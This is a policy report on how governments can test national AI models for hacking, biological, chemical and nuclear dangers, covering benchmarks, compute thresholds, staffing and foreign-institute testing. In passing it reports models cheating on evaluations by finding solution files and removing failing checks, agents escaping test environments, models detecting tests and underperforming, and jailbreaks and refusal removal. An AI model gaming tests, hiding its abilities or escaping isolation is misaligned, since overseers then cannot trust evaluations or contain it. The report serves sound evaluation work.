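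Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The institutes gave it 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. The model handled long attacks much more reliably than GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set.

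The example mostly supports the case against full testing. Since the summer of 2026, anyone with enough computing power has been able to download and run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network. A national model that gets stuck at step 5 gives such a person nothing new. However, none of these published results is for a national model, so we can only guess where one would get stuck.

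Meanwhile, frontier models have solved harder test networks. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. This range has stronger security and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. Again there were no human defenders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and a mistake in the network's set-up helped the models. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

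GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would reach the same level between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. If they do, South Korea will be choosing its two finalists and starting its frontier programme around the time the best free base models become much more dangerous.

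### When a better free model isn't a substitute

The third step assumes that an attacker can use the stronger model just as easily. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, even compressed to half a byte each, take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires a rack of expensive chips. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way needs 35 gigabytes and fits on a single good machine. An attacker without the chips could rent access to Kimi K3, but the company providing it might notice the misuse. A fair comparison is therefore between the national model and the best open model that runs on similar hardware.

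A model can also be strong in one skill despite a low score on a general index, which is the worry with the Emirati and Korean security models. Governments may have data that nobody else can train on, such as records of past cyberattacks or unpublished laboratory work. A model trained on that data could provide information that Kimi K3 can't.

The argument that national models behind the frontier add little risk is stronger when the models are closed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* identifies three national projects that are clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA at its launch, Oman's Moein, which is for internal government use, and a Vietnamese administrative pilot. Outsiders can't download these models or remove their safeguards, so they add even less risk than an open model of the same ability.

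### What a national model inherits

Many national models start with abilities that someone else has already measured. Of the 50 language-model projects in the Sovereign AI Index in January 2026, developers of 40 disclosed how they built their models. Seventeen projects started from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model and four did both. Some of the 23 that used existing models used more than one, which brings the total to 36 base models. Llama accounts for 14 of these, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Qwen for five and OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, for three.

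Tests of a base model still apply to a model built from it if the extra training changed little. For example, a small amount of training on Greek text is unlikely to teach a model how to grow a pathogen, so if careful testers found that the base model couldn't help with this, the Greek version probably can't either.

The result applies less well when the extra training is meant to raise ability, because an old test of the base model is then weak evidence of what the new model can do. K2 Think's training in step-by-step reasoning may have made it better than its base model, Qwen 2.5, at planning a chemical synthesis as well as at mathematics. South Korea's security model is meant to find more software flaws than the models it starts from.

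Safeguards carry over least reliably from a base model to its derivatives. Anyone with the weights can try to remove them, and further training for a harmless purpose can weaken them. DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals were weak to begin with. It occasionally declined one of AISI's tasks, and the testers simply asked again. If testers judged the base model acceptable because it refused a task, their judgement doesn't apply to the derivative, though it might if they found that the base model couldn't do the task even without refusals.

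The cheapest useful check is to run the same tests on the base and the derivative and look for differences.

Testing national models for dangerous capabilities will matter more as the base models they are built on improve. Meta tested its Muse Spark model and found that, before safeguards, its chemical and biological capabilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. Meta decided not to release the model openly in its current form. If Meta had released it openly, as it did Llama, every ministry that built on it would have acquired those capabilities without trying to. Another company may decide to release a similarly capable model.

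### Compute thresholds and Apertus

Legislators needed a quick way to identify models that deserve attention before anyone has tested them, and several chose the amount of computation used in training. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, and more computation has generally produced more capable models.

For the usual kind of language model, a good estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four when the training program works out how to correct the model.

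The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Apertus as a share | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 63% | The Commission can also designate models below the threshold |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, by decree | 10^26 | 6.3% | The system must also be technically advanced and pose wide risks |
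| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 6.3% | The fullest duties fall only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |

The European threshold is the only one that a public European model could soon reach. Apertus would have crossed it if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Germany's planned SOOFI model, with about 100 billion parameters, would cross it at about 17 trillion training tokens if it uses all its parameters for every token.

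Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The formula for training compute should count only those parameters. A version of Qwen3, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, and Epoch estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 235 billion in the formula would give a result more than ten times too high and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

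South Korea's own models appear to fall well below the country's compute threshold. The first stage of training for A.X K1 took about 73 days on at most 1,536 H200 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, the first stage used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. A.X K2 may have used more, but even a team using 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips full-time for six months would reach only about a seventh of the threshold. The law's duties to assess and reduce risks therefore probably don't apply to the models the ministry funds, at least until its frontier programme produces a model.

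### What compute misses

Training computation is a poor guide to ability when models come from different years. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Apertus. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch index, while GPT-4, which took more than three times as much computation to train, scores between 122 and 126. Grok 4 scores 147, and Epoch's speculative estimate of its training computation is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The European rules would therefore presume systemic risk in the obsolete GPT-4 but not in Kimi K2.5.

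A developer can save computation through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model can learn in weeks what the stronger one learned in an enormous training run, and that run doesn't count towards the new model's total computation. Distillation can also produce uneven models, since the new model learns best what its developer asked the stronger one about. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the leading American models at exploits.

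Further training causes a similar problem. A specialised model may get its most dangerous capabilities from a small final stage of training on well-chosen security data, which adds little to the total amount of training.

Finally, a threshold on training doesn't account for capabilities a model gains afterwards. A model with a web browser, a command line and millions of tokens to use can do much more than the same model answering one question. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve even the Zero Energy results. Any user can add these to an open-weight model years after its release.

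A threshold is still useful for catching very large projects early, but it is a poor reason to leave models below it untested. Almost all the national models described so far would fall below it.

### A graded answer

A sensible approach is to give every national model a short screen, followed by a full evaluation if the screen turns up a warning sign. The evidence doesn't justify giving every national model the months of expert work that a frontier model gets, nor does it justify skipping tests, because only a test can confirm that a model is redundant. This approach fits the international guide's advice to use automated tests as a baseline.

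The screen could have three parts. First, the developer reports the base model, the computation used in training, any specialised training data and whether the model was trained on a stronger model's answers. Second, testers remove as much of the model's refusal behaviour as they easily can. They then run automated tests of hacking, biology and chemistry on the model, its base model and the best open model that runs on similar hardware. Third, they have the model attempt a few long tasks using tools, such as attacking a simulated network.

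This needn't take much computing power. AISI allowed each model five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The total is at most 875 million tokens, which would cost about $400 at GLM-5.2's cost per token on the range. Ten full-length attempts at a network would add $460. Staff time would cost far more, though the testing would probably take weeks of it rather than months.

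A full evaluation should follow if the model matches the best comparable open model in any dangerous field, clearly outperforms its own base model in one, has had special training in security, biology or chemistry, or was trained with near 10^25 FLOP of computation. For an open-weight model, all this has to happen before release.

Under these rules, Italy's small Minerva would almost certainly need only the screen, and Apertus and ALIA probably would too. Motif 3 is close enough to the best open models that whether it needs a full evaluation in each field would depend on its results there. The Emirati and Korean security models would get a full cyber evaluation however weak they are at everything else, and so would any model from South Korea's frontier programme.

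Those who want to build first might object that even a screen is bureaucracy for a model meant to translate tax forms. That is a fair objection for very small models, and a government could exempt models below a minimum size unless they had specialised training. For other models, the screen is worth a few weeks' delay, especially since a ministry that plans for it can run much of it while the developers are still refining the model.

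A better objection, from those who want serious testing, is that a quick screen tends to miss things. AISI says its own figures probably understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities. A hurried ministry would understate them further, and could then announce that its model had passed. The remedy is to require a full evaluation when a model comes close to the warning level, not only when it reaches it. The ministry should also report a pass as "no warning signs found", which is a weaker claim than "safe".

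Comparing each model with those already available also becomes a problem over time. If Kimi K3 makes the next model acceptable, and that model makes the one after it acceptable, available models could become very dangerous without anyone having decided to allow it. Some triggers should therefore stay fixed. Finishing The Last Ones even once could be one of them, even though a free model has already done it.

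The scarcity of testers is the hardest part of the original argument to answer. South Korea has six evaluators, and testing a weak national model takes time they could spend on a frontier one. Frontier tests also give several months' warning of what open models may be able to do. If a government can do only one, it should probably help test the frontier. However, the automated part of a screen mostly needs ordinary engineers, whom the developer or a university could supply. It would need the rare specialists only for borderline cases, to judge whether a worrying answer about a pathogen would actually work.

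## The weapons and cyber expertise that testing requires

Fully testing an AI model for dangers requires engineers, equipment and sometimes security clearances, as well as specialists who can judge an answer about a pathogen. The mix depends on the danger. A government can hire skilled hackers on the open market, but it may find nobody who is allowed to tell it what a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons looks like.

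### A danger test, step by step

Institutes differ in their methods, but the work usually goes in this order, with roughly these needs.

| Step | People | Equipment | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who might misuse the model, and how | Weapons or security specialists, intelligence analysts | Very little | Often, to learn what real groups have tried |
| Write the questions | Specialists in the subject | Secure storage | For questions that draw on secret knowledge |
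| Set practical tasks | Software engineers, specialists | Isolated computers, simulated networks | Sometimes |
| Draw out the model's best performance | Machine-learning engineers | Chips, or paid access to the model | Rarely |
| Compare the model with people | Statisticians, experts, volunteers | The same tasks, sometimes a laboratory | Sometimes |
| Advise the decision-makers | Senior staff who understand both the tests and the threat | None | Often |

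The first step produces a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, what they already know and how they would do it. Experts disagree about whom to include. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, leaves out people with no skills, because they would fail at every stage even with a very good model. It also leaves out people with considerable expertise, because they could plan an attack without help. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes experts. It considers whether a model could help people with low or moderate skills get medium-impact weapons, and whether it could help highly skilled people get the worst biological ones. A test that follows the first approach would miss the danger from highly skilled people, so a ministry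 that borrows a test should check whose misuse it covers.

Meta used several tiers of questions, from widely used tests of scientific knowledge, through specialised virology, to a test about human pathogens. A separate set covered designing experiments and working out why they fail.

A newcomer can download the easier test sets, but the most useful ones are hard to get. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute and published by the country's industry ministry, ISED, explains why. A good weapons or hacking test may contain detailed questions and correct answers about how to carry out the dangerous task, so publishing it would be dangerous. Developers' models could also train on the published answers, and a high score might then reflect only memorization. The institute suggests sharing such sets with vetted recipients who need them. A government therefore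 needs secure facilities and trusted staff before anyone will share the questions with it.

A model that can answer questions about an attack may not be able to carry one out, so testers also set practical tasks in which the model uses tools on an isolated computer. Engineers have to stop it from cheating, which would inflate its score. According to the Network's guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models have found solution files that testers left behind, looked up answers online and removed the checks they were failing. Heavy compression or a wrong setting can instead make a model look weaker than it is. This is a particular risk when testers host the model themselves, as they often would with an open-weight national model.

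Elicitation is mostly patient trial and error with instructions and settings. The guide recommends dividing the questions into separate groups, so that testers don't adjust the instructions to suit the very questions they will report. With 100 questions, they might use three to see how the model behaves, 72 to improve the instructions and 25 for the final score. But 25 questions is not many. A final score of 20 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 61 to 91 percent. A precise result needs more questions, which means more of the specialists' time. (The guide treats these proportions as a rule of thumb, and a very large set of questions would need a smaller share for tuning.)

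A model's score also means little until testers know how well people perform. They can give experts the same questions, or have novices attempt a task with and without the model. The second design directly measures uplift, or how much the model helps, but it costs much more.

Finally, someone has to explain to a minister what the result means. Testers can make this easier by agreeing on the experiments and the form of the report before they get the model, a practice called preregistration. The ministry could also decide then which result would delay a release, before it has a bad score that it might want to excuse.

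### Hacking

Cyber testing is the easiest of these fields for a government to enter. Computers can check much of the work, since a model either gets into a machine or doesn't. The main equipment is a cyber range (a simulated network to attack), such as the 32-step range that Kimi K3 once finished. Someone has to build the network, give it realistic weaknesses and estimate how long a human attacker would need.

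Security companies already do similar work. Banks and governments pay them to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and some companies also sell simulated networks for training. Irregular, which tested Kimi K3, specialises in testing AI models. Most governments also have some kind of national cybersecurity agency, so they can recruit a first team from their own staff.

Secret knowledge is harder to buy from contractors. An intelligence agency may know which unpublished software flaws foreign hackers are using, and a contractor usually won't. A test based only on published flaws can still show that a model is a capable attacker, but it doesn't show very well how the model would do against the particular systems that a hostile state is trying to enter.

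A newcomer should be most careful about isolating the test environment. AI agents have already escaped from environments run by companies with far more money than any small institute. A badly isolated cyber range could turn a test into a real attack, possibly on another country's network, so isolation is a good part to leave to an experienced supplier. South Korea's institute wants a shared facility for the same reason.

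### Biology and chemistry

Software can check whether a model broke into a server, but not whether its instructions for growing a virus would work. To test that, specialists have to judge what the model wrote, or testers have to see what people can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work the second method takes. The trial's 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the web, and 76 could use only the web. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They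 worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the people with AI (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent).

Too few participants finished for the trial to show that the models didn't help. The result is compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the web group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

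Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, though it couldn't rule out a slight disadvantage.

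To get this one uncertain answer, Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory with the safety equipment for moderately hazardous organisms, approval from an ethics board and an independent statistician to assign the groups. Two couriers shuffled the samples so that the assessors couldn't tell which group each sample came from. A board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the design and had to authorise publication.

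The participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, counting each session as four hours. Assuming they earned $20 an hour, their pay came to roughly $450,000, close to the EU's average yearly budget for outside testing of one subject. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would need between 500 and 650 people, depending on how strict its statistical test was.

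The answer also goes out of date, because newer models may help more and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial is still useful to governments that could never run one, because it shows how misleading question sets can be. The models already outscored experts on some biology tests, yet the novices in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Much laboratory skill is manual and visual, and a novice can't easily tell when a model's advice is wrong. Testers who elicit a model's abilities poorly will underestimate its danger, while those who rely on high scores on written questions may overestimate it. Guessing which error is larger in a given case requires a specialist who has done the laboratory work.

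A government may already employ such people. The biological and chemical weapons treaties ban the weapons but allow work on protection against them, so countries without weapons programmes can lawfully keep defensive laboratories. Switzerland has a good one at Spiez, which could judge Apertus's answers in chemistry and biology without the country first having to found an institute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that institutes set up something like the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the chemical weapons treaty. Such a board could review test questions and borderline answers, but its members would probably have other jobs and too little time to spend weeks testing a model.

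Basic chemical testing is easier to automate. One test in Amazon's *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) used 1,810 prompts based on a standard chemical hazard label. Amazon also hired the consultancy Deloitte to test for biological risks, so governments can buy at least some of this work. However, a commercial tester may lack a defence laboratory's knowledge, and questions about hazard labels are far from enough to judge a model's weapons risk.

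### Nuclear weapons

Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge raises a legal problem that testing in the other fields doesn't. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article I, they promise not to help any other state make nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the treaty's other members promise not to make or acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

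Article IV of the treaty protects research and nuclear power for peaceful purposes, including the exchange of scientific information, and the treaty contains no list of forbidden knowledge. South Korea and the UAE can therefore know how reactors work, how to protect people from radiation, and how to guard nuclear material and detect its theft. Their scientists can also read the open literature on weapons physics.

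Governments without nuclear weapons can't expect a nuclear-weapon state to give them the details of a working design. A set of questions and correct answers about bomb design would be a partial weapons manual, even if the recipient wanted it only to test an AI model. Lawyers could argue about whether sharing it for that purpose counts as help in making a weapon, but secrecy laws would usually stop the transfer first. American law treats weapons-design information as secret from the moment it exists, and lets the government share limited kinds with allies under special agreements. Britain has had an unusually broad agreement since 1958, while Germany and Japan have nothing comparable.

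Testers in most countries can't fully check a model's answers about weapon design. They might raise a false alarm over a plausible but useless design that the model invented. If the model produced a correct detail that no public source contains, they might miss it, or end up with a secret they couldn't store securely. A willing nuclear-weapon state could run this part of the test and report only its conclusion.

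States without nuclear weapons can do more about theft and smuggling, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes as the main nuclear risk. Getting the material is a larger obstacle for a terrorist group than understanding the physics. When Amazon hired Nemesys Insights for radiological and nuclear testing, the company first examined how non-state groups might get or use illicit material, then moved on to written prompts and uplift studies. Nuclear regulators, customs services and radiation-protection agencies know a lot about such risks, and many states without nuclear weapons have all three.

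The remaining danger is that a model could help another government with a nuclear weapons programme. Such a government may already have nuclear material and trained physicists, so help with design would be more useful to it than to a terrorist group. States without nuclear weapons are poorly placed to test for this.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-staffed team can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when tested. Cues such as an artificial-looking question or a simulated company with no real employees may make the model more cautious or cause it to perform below its ability. The British institute is studying whether models do this, according to The Indian Express.

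Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. NAAIMES recommends reporting any such signs with the results. But a model can respond to the cues without writing anything about them, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure that. Safety tests of cars and medicines have no close equivalent of this problem, since a car doesn't brake better because it has recognised the test track. (A carmaker can program it to cheat, but then there is a person to blame.)

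In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve the problem. If that is right, a government that owns its national model has less of an advantage than it seems. Rost offers his wider conclusions as hypotheses, based on his own judgements of six cases. Access still helps, because testers with the weights can train the model further on a task to see whether hidden ability appears. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Both take skilled researchers, whose expertise is different from that of pathogen specialists.

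The problem is probably smaller for a weak national model, which may be worse at noticing tests. But a model built on a strong base model could inherit the problem, so testers can't rule it out even in a ministry's translation tool.

### Where large institutes find the people

No single profession has all these skills, and the best-equipped institutes get them by working with the rest of their governments. Britain's testers include former weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The United States took a more formal approach in November 2024, when its institute set up a taskforce with partners including the defence department, the energy department and ten of the latter's national laboratories. The energy department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so testers could lawfully consult people able to recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear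 weapons.

The measurement laboratory LNE (2025), a member of France's INESIA, has specialised in testing AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems. This experience is valuable for designing fair tests, but most of it has little to do with weapons. The defence and security secretariat helps steer INESIA, which should make it easier to involve people with security clearances.

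Contractors fill many of the remaining gaps, as they do for the EU, but they may also work for the companies whose models they test. ISED recommends that testers disclose such relationships. *AI Safety Institutes*, written soon after the 2024 Seoul summit, points out that some national security tests may be open only to government bodies authorized to handle sensitive information, which would exclude contractors.

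### What a small state can do

A country with five million people will not reproduce the American laboratories. It can, however, get a surprising amount for nothing.

Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is free. It sends questions to a model, runs tasks in isolated environments, grades the answers and records everything so that another team can check the work. Its parts are interchangeable, so testers can run the same questions on the national model, its base model and a foreign rival. Singapore's Moonshot does some of the same jobs. But the tests that come with such software are mostly public, so models may have trained on them.

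The Network's guide is also free. A team that follows it will avoid many beginners' mistakes, such as using the same questions for tuning and for the final score. The guide is less helpful to a team that can't afford every step, because it leaves open which steps to skip.

INESIA took up that question in July 2026. According to a summary by AISI, INESIA advises testers to start by identifying the decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change it. They should then run light tests for signs of danger that deserve a closer look, and report the limitations clearly.

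A ministry that is about to publish its model's weights could first decide which test results would make it delay the release. If no result would, there is little point in running the tests. If a strong hacking score would, the team should start by testing hacking. This keeps a small team from spending its first year on tests whose results nobody uses. The ministry would still lack specialists, though, and it would need them as soon as a light test found something.

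Hired evaluators can supply some of this expertise for a few weeks. This works best in cyber and fairly well in biology and chemistry, as long as the government has at least one or two people who can write a sensible contract and recognise lazy work. *AI Safety Institutes* also suggests secondments, in which a tester works at a more experienced institute. A tester who spends a year there drawing out models' abilities will bring home skills that no guide can teach. UK AISI wants institutes and companies to share elicitation tools and results, which would help newcomers most. Secondments and shared tools don't get around secrecy, because the host country may keep foreign visitors out of its classified work, and visitors can't take its secrets home.

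Finally, a small state can specialise. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives advice on testing finished applications, not only the models inside them. Other small countries have knowledge that the big institutes lack. A model's safeguards may work in English but fail in Latvian, and few testers in London could detect the failure. An engineer from the national grid can judge whether a model's advice about attacking that grid is realistic. A small institute can offer such work in return for help with pathogens, and the work covers dangers that foreign governments have little reason to study.

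Suppose the country hires twelve people: five engineers, three cyber specialists, two scientists with experience of biological and chemical defence, a statistician, and a director with a security clearance. Even if all of them earned the highest salary that Britain's institute pays below its senior leaders, their pay would total about £1.7 million a year, a small fraction of what the Dutch government committed to GPT-NL. Computing, contractors and secure premises would add to that. The team could screen a national model, run a serious cyber evaluation with contractors' help, and recognise many worrying answers in biology and chemistry. It couldn't repeat Hong's trial, and its two scientists couldn't cover every pathogen and poison. It would have to rely on others to judge answers about nuclear weapon design.

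## Testing by another country's institute

A government that lacks its own specialists can use specialists from another government's institute. A national model's owner can invite these foreign testers to examine it, or they can download the model's weights, if published, and test it without asking anyone. Several institutes can also test the same model in a joint exercise.

### What each kind of test needs

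| | By invitation | Without consent | Joint exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights or a private interface, if possible before release | Published weights, or the product that everyone can use | A model that every team can run, usually one with published weights |
| Version without refusals | The owner can supply one | Testers have to make their own | The institutes have to agree on one |
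| Confidentiality | An agreement that protects the model and the test questions | No agreement with the owner | Terms between the institutes |
| Who receives the findings | The owner, and anyone else the agreement names | The testers' own government, and the public if that government wishes | All the institutes, and the public if they agree to publish |

Testers who use an interface send questions to a model that stays on the owner's computers. This keeps the weights under the owner's control, but it also lets the owner record the questions, which is a problem if the questions draw on secret knowledge about weapons. Testers who have the weights can work in private and train the model further, but the owner has to trust them not to leak the weights.

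A company can put filters around a model to block certain questions and answers, and can switch them off for testers. Models are also trained to refuse some questions, and removing those refusals from the weights takes more work. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI measured the abilities of American models with their filters off. It didn't remove the trained refusals from any model, though it could have tried with GLM-5.2, which it had downloaded. Its figures for how often GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions are therefore a minimum.

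A developer's advice can also improve a test. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that the model's developer, Z.ai, had published. Developers may also know unpublished techniques, which a state that invites testers can tell its developer to share.

A search found no case of a government inviting a foreign institute to test its national model. South Korea's joint exercise with Singapore could have included a national model, but the published report leaves out the models' names. The best-documented invitations are those from private companies to the British institute.

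### American tests of Chinese models

Testing without consent has a much longer record, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software-engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent.

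Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 50.5 percent on one hacking benchmark, against 65.6 percent for GPT-5, but narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. The centre also measured censorship and found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

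The estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier came from nine benchmarks in five subjects. To combine them, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with some level of ability, and each task as a question with some level of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The centre estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

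On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model had performed about as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of the nine were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. An outside tester can add checks like these to a developer's account.

The measured lag still depends on the choice of subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics test, where GPT-5.5 scored 100, but only about 32 percent on a hacking test where GPT-5.5 scored 71. CAISI gave all five subjects equal weight. Giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag, and counting only hacking would probably have lengthened it.

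### When a rival government is the judge

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department runs CAISI and also wants American companies to lead the world in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It also points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one.

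There are good reasons to trust the measurements themselves. CAISI reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own results to check that it was running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 properly. It has also published findings favorable to Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known attacks hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as an American model about four months older, which is consistent with the British AI Security Institute's estimate of a four to seven month lag for leading open models.

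The politics is more visible in what the centre chooses to test and publish. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June 2026, yet CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Either the ban ended quickly or it did not cover Chinese models. A centre that publishes the faults of foreign models but not those of American ones can mislead buyers even if its results are all accurate.

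Much of this work also doesn't test dangerous capabilities, and hacking is the only one that these reports measure at all thoroughly. Whether a model agrees with party talking points matters to a ministry choosing a chatbot, but it has no bearing on weapons. The biology test for GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

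The tests were quick. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the model came out, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took only a week. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark. They still found that its safeguards had not stopped it from writing exploits or attacking a simulated network. Even partial results like these would be useful to a ministry about to publish a national model's weights.

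### What institutes learned by testing together

The Network has run several joint exercises, which have mainly examined the tests themselves. For the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. The tests covered general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up when answering from a supplied text. The teams found that small differences in method could change the results for the same model.

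Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Telugu and Malay. They translated over 6,000 prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and software graded the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the software graders varied between languages. An institute that relied on software that grades English answers well could therefore misjudge a model's behaviour in Telugu.

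Later in 2025 the Network moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants said they were mainly studying how to test agents, not judging the models.

Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all come from private companies, so none is a national model in the sense used here. The exercises also included little testing related to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They are still the best evidence on whether one government could accept another's test results, and they show that the first government would need to know exactly how the other had run the test.

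### How Britain lost early access, and got it back

Britain's institute shows how much a tester can depend on a foreign government. In April 2026 it was the only evaluator outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview. When Liz Kendall offered to share the institute's lessons with other middle powers, she told reporters that the offer should not weaken ties with Washington.

Meanwhile, the American government was taking more control over who had access to new models. By May, CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners who get their restricted models. The White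 House calls this voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagree.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting the British institute test it, although American testers had access. This was the first time the institute had missed early tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to Anthropic. But he added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

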